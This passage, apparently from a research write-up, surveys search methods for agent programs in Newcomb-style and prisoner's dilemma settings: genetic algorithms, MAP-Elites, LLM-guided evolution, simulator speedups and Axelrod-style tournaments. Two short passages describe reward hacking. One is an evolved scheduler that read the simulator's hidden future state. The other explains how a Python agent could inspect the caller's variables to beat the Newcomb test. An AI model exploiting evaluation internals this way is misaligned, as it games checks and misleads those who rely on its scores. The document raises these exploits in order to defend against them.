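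Rewarding only the first search would stop this, but it would still build in the researcher's opinion about how a good agent works, which may be wrong. In the ten-instruction example, giving a point for each correct instruction requires already knowing the correct program, so there would be no need to look for it. It seems safer to get partial credit from the environments. For instance, the researcher could add easy dilemmas in which the other party's program is only one word long, so that a single comparison earns a reward.

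### Searching with a population

Hill climbing keeps one program at a time. A genetic algorithm keeps many and combines parts of them:

1. Generate a population of random programs, usually as strings of a fixed length.
2. Run each program and record its fitness.
3. Choose pairs of parents at random, favouring the fitter ones.
4. Cut both parents at the same point and swap the pieces after it (crossover). Occasionally change a random character as well (mutation).
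5. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

In the suite, one table might cooperate only with its twin and another only with the simulating predictor, and each would score 3. If the entries for the prisoners come before those for the boxes, a cut in the middle produces a child that cooperates with both and scores 4.

Jefferson's team evolved their ant using a genetic algorithm with a population of 65,536. After 200 generations and about ten hours on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, one ant collected all 89 stones in exactly the 200 steps allowed.

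Koza's genetic programming does the same with trees, which can differ in size and shape:

1. Choose the functions, and the inputs and actions that can go at the ends of the branches.
2. Generate a population of random trees and record the fitness of each.
3. Fill a small part of the next generation (10% in Koza's experiments) with copies of existing trees, favouring fit ones.
4. Fill the rest by crossover. Pick a random point in each of two parents and swap everything below those points.
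5. Go back to running the trees, and stop when one solves the problem or time runs out.

Koza illustrates crossover with two logical formulas, "not D1, or both D0 and D1" and "D1 or not D0, or neither D0 nor D1". Swapping "not D1" in the first with "neither D0 nor D1" in the second turns the first into "neither D0 nor D1, or both D0 and D1". Koza calls this exclusive-or, but it is the opposite, because it is true when the two inputs match. Crossover has turned two parents that each give the right answer for three of the four possible inputs into a child that is right for all four.

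A single run can easily fail. In 111 runs on the ant problem, each with 1,000 trees per generation for 51 generations, Koza's method succeeded 43% of the time. He calculates how many independent runs make success 99% likely. If each run succeeds with probability p, the number is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), which is about eight here, or 408,000 trees in total. Larger populations did not reduce this total. Doubling the population raised the success rate to 67% and halved the number of runs needed, so the total stayed the same. With 4,000 trees per generation, the total rose to 612,000.

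Populations tend to fill up with variants of one good program, which is a problem if the path to a better one starts from something mediocre. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites that keeps the best program of each behavioural type:

1. Choose a few features of behaviour and divide their possible values into cells.
2. Generate some random programs, run them, and record the fitness and features of each. Keep the fittest program in each cell.
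3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its program.
4. Run the copy and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or its occupant is less fit. Then return to step 3.

In the harder suite, one feature could be whether the agent searches the other party's text. The program that searches but ignores the result still scores 1.9, but it no longer competes with "always cooperate" because the two are in different cells. The algorithm therefore keeps it, and a later change can make it use the result, raising the score to 3.8. This works only because the researcher guessed that searching the text was worth recording. If she had instead recorded how many times the agent cooperates, the program would have shared a cell with "always cooperate" and the algorithm would have discarded it.

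Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than algorithms that look only for the best one, though they called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all its experiments. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) write in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the algorithm needs many fitness evaluations, so it may take too long when the environments are slow to run.

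### Language models as the mutation step

A programmer who edits a Python file rarely produces one that won't run, and a language model can now make similar edits automatically. The search shows the model a program and its results and asks for a better version. It then runs the new version and decides whether to keep it, as before. Kumar and colleagues credit Lehman and colleagues with first showing that evolution works with edits made by a language model. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, a later Google DeepMind system, as the first to combine language models with evolutionary search and surpass the best human solutions in mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method to scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication.

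Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, note that AlphaEvolve primarily targets single problems, such as packing circles into a space. A program for such a problem only has to solve that problem, but an agent program must also work in environments that were not part of the search.

Li and colleagues built a system that is closer to what a search for agents needs. It evolves players for a three-a-side game of capture the flag at sea, each a Python file of 500 to 1,700 lines. To choose a parent, the system considers both a program's score and how rarely it has been a parent. The language model receives the parent's code, the rules, the results against each opponent and one of five instructions, which range from tuning the constants to designing a completely different algorithm. The model returns a whole new file. If the file passes syntax and interface checks, it plays three games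 against each opponent.

The model changes which programs are neighbours in the fitness landscape. Two files that differ in fifty lines are one step apart if the model is likely to generate the edit. In the harder suite, it could add the text search and the decision based on it in one edit, so there would be no fitness valley to cross.

Li and colleagues still found plateaus, with long periods of stagnation that ended in sudden jumps. One run went from 0.377 to 0.617 at iteration 200, on a score that combines the win rate with the margin of victory. Other jumps came between iterations 80 and 370, so a researcher who gives up after a hundred flat iterations may stop too soon. Noise was also a serious problem. In preliminary tests, three-game scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores based on 20 to 40 games, which makes them almost useless for choosing between programs. The system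 therefore replays the most promising programs 20 times against each opponent. The final score was 0.521 with these replays and 0.385 without them, but each version was run only once.

Some of the evolved players look ahead by trying 23 headings and simulating the next 1.5 seconds of each. None of the hand-written starting programs did this. Li and colleagues call it an innovation but also say that it adapts a robotics method from 1997. The language model may already have known that method.

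Language models are trained on text that includes the arguments about Newcomb's problem, so a model used to write agents could produce a one-boxer from memory if it sees a function called `newcomb`. The result would then reflect the training text, when the researcher wants to know what selection by payoff produces. She can rename the functions and shuffle the action labels, but a good model may recognise the problem anyway. Random mutation avoids this difficulty but is slower. A claim that a search discovered one-boxing would be stronger if the researcher repeated the search with random mutation, using programs small enough for random changes to work.

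### Tournaments, Pareto selection and hill climbing compared

When language models propose the changes, the search still needs a rule for choosing which programs to build on. In April 2026, Borthwick and colleagues compared three systems with different rules. All three used Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite programs, and each had 1,500 evaluations. One evaluation is one run of one program on one example.

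Their own system, RoboPhD, holds tournaments. In each round, three programs face the same 20 randomly chosen training examples, and the results update their Elo ratings. As in chess, beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. GEPA uses Pareto selection. It tests candidates on a separate validation set and keeps every program that is the best on at least one example, even if its average is poor. Autoresearch does greedy hill climbing in a single long session, keeping a change only if the validation score improves. Borthwick and colleagues also ran a "King of the Hill" version of RoboPhD, in which a challenger replaces the champion only if it wins. This version also does hill climbing but keeps the rest of RoboPhD's machinery.

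In the first of the four tasks, ARC-AGI, a program has to work out the rule behind a set of grid puzzles. In the second, scheduling, it has to find the cheapest way to finish a computing job by a deadline, using cheap machines that may become unavailable or expensive ones that won't. In the third it writes database queries, and in the fourth it answers numerical questions about company filings that average 123,000 words. Scheduling scores are costs in dollars, so lower is better. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

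| Task | Starting program | Tournament | King of the Hill | Autoresearch (hill climbing) | GEPA (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 27.8 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Scheduling | 96.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| Database queries | 52.2 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Company filings | 17.7 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 40.0 |

The tournament beat both rival systems on three tasks out of four. However, the results for King of the Hill cast doubt on whether tournaments are better than hill climbing. King of the Hill did better than the tournament on two tasks and worse on the other two, and its lead on ARC-AGI was about five puzzles out of 400. Borthwick and colleagues call the contest very close and suggest that much of RoboPhD's advantage over Autoresearch comes from its other features. One of these lets the language model test a new program on earlier examples and revise it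 before it competes. Removing that step lowered the tournament's score on the company filings by 9.2 points.

How a system uses its evaluations also matters. When Autoresearch used 100 validation examples instead of 200, its score on database queries rose from 51.6 to 60.7, a larger difference than any between the search systems on that task. GEPA and Autoresearch both improved on all four tasks with the smaller set, because it left more evaluations for trying new programs. However, the comparison gives only one score for each system and task, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary across repeated searches. The people who ran it had also built one of the systems.

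Scheduling is the task most like a search for agents in dilemmas, because the program makes its decisions in plain Python without calling a language model. On this task, the two hill climbers came first and second, and the tournament came last. The winning program has only 87 lines. It switches back to cheap machines only when they have been available for a while, and moves to expensive ones when it runs short of spare time. Borthwick and colleagues suggest that gradual adjustment helps more than variety on a task this compact.

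During development, the same hill climber also wrote a scheduler that cheated by reading the future availability of cheap machines from the simulator's memory, which brought the cost down to 85.4. Borthwick and colleagues then redesigned the task to hide the simulator's internals.

The Newcomb function of the previous section can be exploited in a similar way. In Python, a function can inspect the variables of the code that called it. `box_b` is set only after the prediction, so an agent program can check whether it exists, one-box if it doesn't, and take both boxes if it does, which earns $1,001,000. A lookup table can't do this, but a researcher who evolves ordinary Python should run each agent in a separate process and send it only its observation.

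### When plain hill climbing is enough

If there are few enough programs to try them all, as with the 16 tables of the suite, no search method is necessary. For larger sets, hill climbing is a sensible first method, and it is enough when each useful part of a program raises fitness by itself and comparisons between programs are reliable.

Restarts are an easy way to check whether a population would help. If climbs from very different random programs keep ending at the same high score, a population probably wouldn't help much. If they end at different scores, the landscape has local optima, and Koza's formula gives the number of restarts needed. For example, if one climb in ten reaches the best program, 44 climbs give a 99% chance that at least one will. If that is too many to run and the researcher has a good idea of which behaviours to keep apart, MAP-Elites becomes attractive.

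Random sampling is also a useful baseline for hill climbing. Cauwet and Teytaud generated as many random strategies as possible, played them against each other and picked the best. They found that this "works even when nothing else works", though they trained each method only once per game, for 24 hours. If hill climbing can't beat random sampling with the same number of runs, its small changes aren't helping the search.

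That would happen in the harder suite, where almost all climbs by small random changes would end at 2. More restarts would hardly help. The researcher could instead change the form of the agents, for example by adding a function that reports whether a text contains a call to the agent. In an expression tree, the best rule would then be a single IF, which random changes could easily find. But the harder suite was meant to test whether agents could recognise the call themselves, and the new function would do this for them, just as the run bit did.

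## Making the simulation fast enough

How fast a simulator needs to be depends on how many steps the whole search takes, which is the product of four numbers:

total steps = candidates × environments × repetitions × steps per run

Suppose a researcher runs each of 10,000 agent programs 100 times in each of four environments, to average out luck, and each run lasts 50 steps. The search takes 200 million steps, which is a little over two days at 1,000 steps a second or 200 seconds at a million. Because the total number of steps is a product of these numbers, cutting the repetitions from 100 to one saves as much time as making the simulator 100 times faster, and it may be much easier.

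### What speed buys

The ten-instruction program of the previous section, with 16 possible instructions for each slot, has 2^40 versions. If only the complete program earns anything, the search has no partial results to guide it and may have to try every version. That takes about 35 years at 1,000 evaluations a second and about 13 days at a million. Adding two instructions multiplies the number of versions by 256, so even at a million evaluations a second the search would take about nine years.

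Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so a blind search needs twice the speed to cover one more bit in the same time. A simulator that is a thousand times faster therefore lets the search cover programs about ten bits longer. Choosing among 16 instructions takes four bits, so ten bits is about two and a half instructions.

The picture changes when fitness gives some guidance:

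| What earns a reward | Proposals needed | At 1,000 a second | At a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the complete program | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 13 days |
| Each correct half | 3 million | 52 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Each correct instruction | 470 | Half a second | Half a millisecond |

Rewarding each half shortens the search by a factor of about 350,000, which is more than most researchers can hope to get from better software. Faster simulation helps most in the middle row, or when a researcher wants to repeat a search hundreds of times. In the top row, finding an environment that rewards part of the program would help more.

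### Noise and shared luck

The number of repetitions can easily become the largest of the four numbers. In the coin-flip environment, the agent's choice changes the payoff by $1,000, while the coin gives the payoff a standard deviation of $500,000.

The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs each program needs. Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect:

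runs per program ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

The factor 15.7 is for a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. With σ = 500 and δ = 1, each program needs about 3.9 million runs. With the two million runs of the previous section, the expected difference is two standard errors, and the test would miss it about half the time. Comparing two programs takes more than two hours at 1,000 runs a second and about eight seconds at a million. Since the number of runs grows with the square of σ/δ, a thousandfold gain in speed lets the researcher detect differences only about 32 times smaller.

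With the shared coin flips of the previous section, one run of each program is enough, provided the researcher knows that the coin is the only source of randomness. More generally, if shared random numbers give the two payoffs a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 90%.

Comparing candidates under the same random conditions works best when all the random events happen before the agents act. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a fast simulator of the online strategy game Generals.io. In this game, chance determines only the map and the starting positions. Everything after that follows from the players' moves, so a researcher can test two candidates on the same maps.

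Shared luck is harder to arrange when chance events happen during the run. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator of attacks on a computer network in which a seed (a starting number for the random number generator) fixes every chance event, so two runs with the same seed and the same actions are identical. But one generator supplies the random numbers for all the agents' actions in a run. If one candidate takes an extra action that uses a random number, every later event may come out differently, and the two candidates no longer share their luck. The researcher can avoid this by giving each kind of event its own generator, or by drawing all the random numbers before the run starts.

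When there are few chance events, she can also do without random numbers. The coin has two outcomes, so running the program once with each gives its exact average. Ten independent coins would take 1,024 runs, still far fewer than 3.9 million.

### Compiled simulators and graphics processors

Once the researcher has cut the repetitions to what the problem needs, the next step can be to speed up the simulator itself. Ordinary Python runs a program one instruction at a time, with considerable overhead for each. A compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand, and a graphics processor (GPU) can then carry out the same instructions for thousands of runs at once. Many recent simulators use JAX, a Python library, for both compiling and running on a GPU.

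Straka and colleagues measured the speedup from their JAX rewrite separately from the speedup from using a GPU. On the same 64-thread processor, an older simulator of Generals.io ran 8,800 steps a second and the JAX version ran 684,000, which is about 78 times faster. On one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, the JAX version ran 262,144 games in parallel and reached 42.8 million steps a second, another 63 times faster.

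Such a rewrite used to take a specialist months. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a language model rewrite five simulators for between five cents and about six dollars each. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) describes a similar rewrite of a ship-steering simulator. The table gives steps per second before and after.

| Simulated world | Older or fuller version | Faster version | Source |
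|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | 21,000 (one process) | 500 million (RTX 5090) | Karten and colleagues |
| Pong | 60 million (C, ordinary processor) | 275 million (RTX 5090) | Karten and colleagues |
| Game Boy emulator | 167,000 (32 cores) | 239,000 (the same 32 cores) | Karten and colleagues |
| Generals.io | 8,800 (64 threads) | 42.8 million (H200) | Straka and colleagues |
| Ship navigation | 3,153 (32 processes) | 1.28 million (H100 NVL) | *JaxNaviSim* |
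| Network defence | 144 (laptop, one copy) | 250,000 (same laptop, 4,096 copies) | Jankowski |

These figures are hard to compare because a step in one world may involve far more work than a step in another. The largest gain, for Pokémon, is also due in large part to a slow starting point, since the original is a server for people to play each other online and wasn't designed for training. The C version of Pong was already fast, and its speed increased less than fivefold.

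The speeds for Pokémon, Pong and Generals.io are for players that move at random, which takes almost no computation. When Karten and colleagues had a small neural network choose the moves in Pong, the speed fell from 275 million steps a second to 140 million. An agent program that analyses its opponent's code will also take time, and a faster environment won't shorten that analysis.

Most of the gain from a GPU comes from running many copies of the simulation at once. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports that a single JAX environment was sometimes slower than the ordinary Python version, and that the large gains came with about 2,000 copies on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. Jankowski's simulator gets a similar speedup without a GPU, running about 300 steps a second with one copy and 250,000 with 4,096.

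Plain hill climbing is hard to run in parallel because it tests one change at a time. The researcher can run that test across many environments and repetitions at once, but in a small suite this leaves most of the hardware idle. An easier way to use the hardware is to start thousands of climbs from different random programs, since they don't depend on each other. She could also test all 150 single changes to the ten-instruction program at once and keep the best.

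GPUs also handle branching badly. Karten and colleagues' Pokémon simulator computes the effects of all 1,370 possible moves at every step, because different copies of the simulation may need different moves. A batch that mixed the suite's four environments could similarly compute all four for every run. The researcher can avoid this by giving each environment its own batch.

### Running millions of different programs

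The same difficulty is worse for the agents, because a search has to run many different programs, whereas the simulators above usually run the same player in every copy of a world. Roy and Kelly (2026) built *Galop* for this. The threads of an Nvidia GPU come in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Galop gives each group one program, which its 32 threads run on 32 different test cases.

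On an H100, another data-centre GPU, Galop evolved a million programs for 100 generations in 2.70 seconds, with 32 test cases for each program. On an RTX 5070 Ti, a consumer card, the same run took 3.31 seconds. The H100 therefore scores more than 30 million programs a second, and at that rate a blind search through all 2^40 ten-instruction programs would take about ten hours. In their largest test, Roy and Kelly evolved 2.15 billion programs for 100 generations in a median of 2.23 hours.

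The programs in these tests were formulas of at most 50 instructions, evolved to fit data, with no loops or conditional jumps. Roy and Kelly point out that agents are harder to run this way. The 32 test cases of a formula are independent, but an agent that acts over time has to finish one step before it can begin the next. One-shot dilemmas are closer to formulas, since each possible observation could be a test case. The two-bit suite has only four observations, so it would use only four of the 32 threads.

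Roy and Kelly say it is an open question whether such enormous populations improve the search, and one of their results suggests that they can be wasteful. On the benchmark formula Nguyen 4, runs with 10,000 programs per generation succeeded 28% of the time, and runs with 100,000 succeeded 44% of the time. By Koza's formula for restarts, a 99% chance of at least one success requires about 14 of the small runs, which is 14 million programs in total, or about eight of the large runs, which is 80 million. On this problem, it is better to use a faster simulator for more restarts than for a bigger population.

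At these speeds, simulation may account for little of the search time. With a million programs and 32 test cases, Galop spent only 8% of its time running the programs, so even an infinitely fast simulator would have shortened the search by at most 8%. Choosing parents and producing offspring on the CPU took 39%, and packing the programs and moving data to and from the GPU took another 33%. The researcher should therefore measure where the time goes before rewriting anything.

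### Running less

A search can often save time by skipping runs. Galop stores the fitness of programs that pass unchanged into the next generation, so it doesn't need to run them again. This is safe because a deterministic program in a deterministic environment always gets the same payoff.

In fair environments, programs that give the same answers earn the same payoff, so the researcher can also store results by behaviour. In the two-bit suite, she can run a new program on the four observations and look up its score in a list of 16. The search never has to simulate more than 16 programs, however many it generates.

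Stored answers can also replace the predictor's run of the agent. If a deterministic agent has already answered "one-box" to an observation, it will give the predictor the same answer. This shortcut changes the dilemma if the agent randomises. A program that cooperates with its twin half the time earns 2.25 points on average if each copy tosses its own coin. If the environment reuses the first copy's answer for the second, the twins always match and the average falls to 2.

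Early stopping saves time on weak candidates. Suppose the current program scores 3 out of 4 on the suite, and a new one scores 0 in the first environment. The new program can then reach 3 at best. Hill climbing only accepts improvements, so the search can drop the new program without running the other three environments.

When scores are noisy, early stopping risks discarding good programs. Giving each of 1,000 candidates 1,000 runs takes a million runs. The researcher could instead give each candidate ten runs, give the best 100 another 100 runs each, and give the best ten of those another 1,000 each. This takes only 30,000 runs, but it drops a good program that is unlucky in its first ten. In the coin-flip environment with independent coins, a program's score over ten runs depends almost entirely on luck, so the first cut would be nearly random. The researcher should therefore give all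 candidates the same random draws before adding any early stopping.

Step limits keep a few endless programs from using up most of the time. If 99 programs out of 100 finish in 50 steps and the last one loops until it reaches a limit of 10,000, the looping program accounts for two thirds of all the steps. Lowering the limit to 500 cuts the total from 14,950 steps to 5,450. Straka and colleagues stop any game that reaches 2,048 turns and count it as a draw. But a low limit also excludes programs that need many steps, including those that simulate their opponents.

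The last way to save runs is to guess a program's fitness without running it. Kumar and colleagues, who need 317 battles of 80,000 steps to rate one Core War program, suggest filtering out weak candidates with a model that predicts the rating from the code. This is worth considering when the model is much faster than the simulation, as it would be in Core War, but pointless for a dilemma that takes a microsecond to simulate. The model may also give a low rating to a good program that looks unlike any it learned from.

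### What a predictor costs

A predictor that runs the agent makes each evaluation slower. In the five-line Newcomb function, it doubles the number of agent runs. If the agent randomises and the predictor has to estimate how often it one-boxes, 100 trial runs give a standard error of up to five percentage points, and each evaluation takes 101 runs.

Nested simulation slows the search far more. When agent and predictor simulate each other to a depth of ten levels, as in the earlier example, one evaluation takes 2,047 runs of the agent, which cancels out eleven doublings of speed. A computer that can run the agent a million times a second then completes fewer than 500 evaluations a second, and the blind search through 2^40 programs goes from 13 days back up to about 71 years.

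If the predictor is itself a program in the simulated world, the simulator has to run its steps as well as the agent's. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* suggests giving the predictor ten turns before the agent gets one, so that the agent can't interfere with it. The simulator would then carry out eleven instructions for each one the agent executes. Stored answers are little help here, because the agent can observe the predictor's work.

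The number of opponents each program plays also multiplies the computing time. If 1,000 programs all play one another, each generation takes 499,500 games. Giving each program ten opponents takes about 10,000 games, although a program's score then depends partly on which opponents it happened to play.

### When a language model writes the candidates

This arithmetic assumes that new programs take almost no time or money to produce. That is true of random mutations, which take a tiny fraction of a second, but a language model needs several seconds and some money to write a program. Kumar and colleagues use 1,000 iterations to evolve each champion, with the model writing the candidates. A thousand random proposals would cover only about ten bits of program length, so such a search depends almost entirely on the model proposing good programs.

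Suppose the model takes ten seconds to write a program and the simulator takes one second to score it. Making the simulator a thousand times faster shortens each cycle from 11 seconds to about ten, so the search can try only about 10% more programs in the same time. The researcher would do better to keep the scoring time at one second and run each program a thousand times as often, in more environments and against more opponents. This makes a lucky score less likely to mislead the search, which matters more when there are few candidates.

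The efficiency of a search also depends on the price of each proposal. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that a single invalid or redundant candidate can waste the prompt, the model call and the evaluation. It therefore asks the model for several different programs in one response, so that they share the cost of the prompt. *FrugalEvo* (2026) compares search methods by how quickly the best score rises with spending on the language model, up to a fixed budget. A cheaper model may also be good enough. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini because larger models brought no significant improvement in their preliminary tests.

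A slow simulator can still delay such a search. At a million steps a second, the 317 Core War battles take about 25 seconds, which is longer than many models need to write a short program.

### What a fast simulator leaves out

Making a simulator faster usually means leaving something out. *JaxNaviSim* reaches 9.2 million steps a second on an H100 NVL when it only moves the ships, but 1.28 million when it also produces the full observations and checks for collisions. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues simulate more than 10,000 evolving creatures on one GPU. They chose a grid world because it takes little compute.

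Some of these omissions are harmless, but one in Jankowski's simulator changes the task. In the full version, the network's defenders read a summary of its event logs, in which signs of an attack are mixed with ordinary traffic. The fast version replaces the logs with a single alert level for each machine. Both versions have the same network state, rewards and timing of actions, yet Jankowski warns that agents trained in one do not work in the other. He recommends the fast version for debugging the training code and estimating costs, and uses the full version for results that depend on what the agents observe.

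The run bit in the four-environment suite is a similar shortcut. It reduces the agent to a four-entry table, which a computer can run very quickly, but it also gives the agent the information it was supposed to work out. The harder suite, where the agent reads the other party's program, would be a poor fit for the fastest systems. Galop's programs have at most 50 instructions and no loops, so they couldn't scan text of arbitrary length for a call to the agent. JAX needs fixed-size arrays, so the researcher would have to set a maximum length for the text.

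lemonhope worried about a version of this problem. An environment file in the proposed automaton states where each agent starts, and working out where the agent ends and the world begins may be the difficult part of being embedded. lemonhope's answer was to pause the agent while other programs copy and use its code, so that it has to work out what has happened before it acts. But this adds steps to every run, and a search for speed would be tempted to remove them.

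A fast version can also be wrong, and a search will reward any program that benefits from the mistake, as it rewarded the scheduler that read the simulator's memory. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator and checked that every square matched the official game on every turn. Karten and colleagues also compare whole runs, but they found that this wasn't enough to repair a physics simulator. The language model produced no usable version in 42 attempts, because it couldn't trace the failures to causes such as a force with the wrong sign. It succeeded in five attempts when it had separate tests for each part. They also take agents trained in the fast version and run them in the original, and they note that a stronger agent may reach situations that earlier tests never covered.

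A search can use the same arrangement, with the fast version scoring millions of candidates and the full version checking the best few. Jankowski's full simulator runs 144 steps a second, so 1,000 runs of 200 steps take about 23 minutes, which is practical at the end of a search. This check will expose a winner that relied on a simplification in the fast version. It can't recover a program that reads the logs well, because the fast version has no logs and so never gave such a program a higher score.

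## What search finds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The easiest way to check whether a fast search works is to run it on a problem that others have already searched, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the longest record. Two players play many rounds with the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 otherwise). Each player sees all the earlier moves but doesn't know which round will be the last. Researchers call the agent programs "strategies".

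Repetition lets a player reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. No player reads, copies or simulates the other's program, so a player can learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves.

### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

The earliest search on record is in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987). Axelrod had invited people to submit strategies to two tournaments, and tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move, and it was the simplest entry in the first tournament. To see what evolution could produce from a random start, Axelrod then ran a genetic algorithm against tournament programs.

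Each of his evolving strategies looks up its next move in a table of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries, one for each possible history. Six more entries supply imaginary moves for the three rounds before the match begins. A strategy is therefore a string of 70 letters, each C or D. There are about 1.2 × 10^21 such strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 37 million years.

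He chose eight entries from the second tournament as opponents. A strategy's scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in its score against the whole field. He did 40 runs, each with a population of 20, 50 generations and matches of 151 rounds. That comes to about 48 million rounds, which a modern simulator could finish in under a minute.

Most runs produced strategies very similar to tit for tat. The evolved strategies kept cooperating with a cooperative opponent, retaliated when its defection was unprovoked, and went back to cooperating once it cooperated again. They made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time.

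In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median strategy scored at least 450 points against tit for tat's 428. These strategies defect in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to test how the opponent reacts. They then exploit one of the eight opponents and apologise to most of the others. They lose some cooperation with two opponents, but their gains outweigh this loss. None of the programs people had submitted could do this.

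Axelrod hadn't expected evolution to do much better than tit for tat, and he discovered that it could only because he repeated the run so many times. Tit for tat is a local optimum here, because a strategy like it that starts to defect in the first round loses points unless it already has the right responses to what happens next. With a success rate of 11 in 40, a researcher would need 15 runs for a 99% chance of seeing the better kind of strategy at least once, according to Koza's formula for restarts. When Axelrod gave each offspring only one parent, so that there was no crossover, the rate fell to five in 40, and the same chance would require 35 runs. The difference between the two rates is barely statistically significant.

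He also declined to call the 11 winners better than tit for tat in general. They did better against a fixed mix of eight opponents, but he thought they were probably not very robust in other environments.

### Opponents that evolve as well

Axelrod did ten more runs in which the 20 members of the population played one another. Cooperation declined at first, because hardly any strategies responded to it and defecting was the best reply to an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, cooperation increased as strategies that returned it began to spread.

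Arithmetic shows why a reversal is possible. In a match of 151 rounds, two tit for tat players score 453 each, and two constant defectors score 151 each. When tit for tat plays a constant defector, it scores 150 and the defector scores 155. A single tit for tat player among 19 defectors averages 150 points a match, slightly less than they do. But two among 18 defectors average 166 each, while the defectors average 151. As *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, both tit for tat and constant defection are equilibria of the repeated game, so where a population ends up can depend on where it starts.

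Finite state machines can retain a record of a defection for longer than a three-round table can. In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work he first circulated in 1989, Miller started with random machines and evolved them by having them play each other. Dworman, Kimbrough and Laing (1995) summarise his results in *On Automated Discovery of Models Using Genetic Programming*. After an initial adjustment, cooperation and payoffs rose until they levelled off, and the best machines tended to become simpler. The top machines did reasonably well against the entries to the second tournament, which they had not played before.

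In Kristian Lindgren's 1991 tournament, which Arthur describes in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, strategies can evolve longer memories. Successful strategies reproduce, unsuccessful ones die, and players occasionally make mistakes. A mutation can change a strategy's instructions or let it take account of more past moves. A search can add memory without changing how a strategy behaves. If a strategy is a table of responses to the opponent's last move, the researcher can double the table to cover the last two moves and fill in the new entries so that the responses stay the same. Later mutations can then change one entry at a time.

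### The 2017 tournament

The largest study of trained strategies is *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017). They used the Axelrod library, an open-source Python collection of more than 200 strategies, many of them from the scientific literature. They trained against over 170 opponents, whereas earlier researchers had usually trained against a handful.

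The trained strategies took several forms. The best-performing lookup table has 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. A variant called Gambler stores a probability of cooperating in each entry instead of a fixed move. Other forms included finite state machines, hidden Markov models (state machines that choose their moves and next states at random, with trained probabilities), and small neural networks that receive 17 facts about the match so far, such as how often each side has defected.

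An evolutionary algorithm trained everything except the Gamblers. By default, it ran for 500 generations with a population of 40, keeping the best ten in each generation. This produced about 15,000 new candidates, so playing each one once against 170 opponents, with 200 rounds per match, takes about 500 million rounds. A particle swarm algorithm trained the Gamblers. It repeatedly adjusts the settings of many candidates, moving each candidate towards both its own best settings so far and the best found by the others.

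Some of their smaller results make good first tests for a new search. If a table uses only the last round and its entries are fixed moves, there are 16 possible tables. Training then produces Grudger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the table uses the opponent's last move and the player's own last two, there are 256 possibilities, and training found Winner12, a strategy that other researchers had already published, in fewer than ten generations. A search that can't reproduce these results against the same opponents probably has a bug. *Automata playing iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also searches tables, trying every one of 4 or 16 bits and using a genetic algorithm for those of 64 bits. Tit for tat did not come first among the 16-bit tables, and some of the 64-bit ones also beat it.

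Harper and colleagues entered 176 strategies in their main tournament, and each strategy played the other 175 in matches of 200 rounds. They repeated the whole tournament 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies make random choices. The 11 strategies that ranked highest had all been trained.

| Rank | Strategy | Points per round | Matches won out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained lookup table | 2.955 | 48 |
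| 2 | Trained hidden Markov model | 2.954 | 41 |
| 3 | Trained 16-state machine | 2.952 | 57 |
| 4 | Trained Gambler | 2.938 | 41 |
| 11 | Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 | 34 |
| 12 | DBS, designed by people | 2.857 | 32 |
| Below 15 | Always defect | Below 2.84 | 162 |

Three quite different forms of program finished within 0.003 points of one another, so the form seems to matter little here. Their order is also weak evidence that one form is better than another. With 50,000 repetitions the averages are accurate to about 0.0001, but only for these particular programs against these opponents. Another training run could easily have produced a slightly better state machine or a slightly worse table.

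### Scoring well without winning matches

None of the leaders defects first, so they settle into mutual cooperation with the other strong strategies, and they retaliate quickly against the weak ones. Constant mutual cooperation would earn 3 points a round. An average of 2.955 is high for a field that includes a strategy that always defects, because no opponent can average more than 1 against it, so the leaders must be earning more than 3 against at least one other opponent.

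One of the trained Gamblers is small enough to show how. It remembers only the last round, and its whole program is four probabilities of cooperating:

| What happened in the last round | Tit for tat | Trained Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 0.52 |
| Only this player defected | 1 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.12 |

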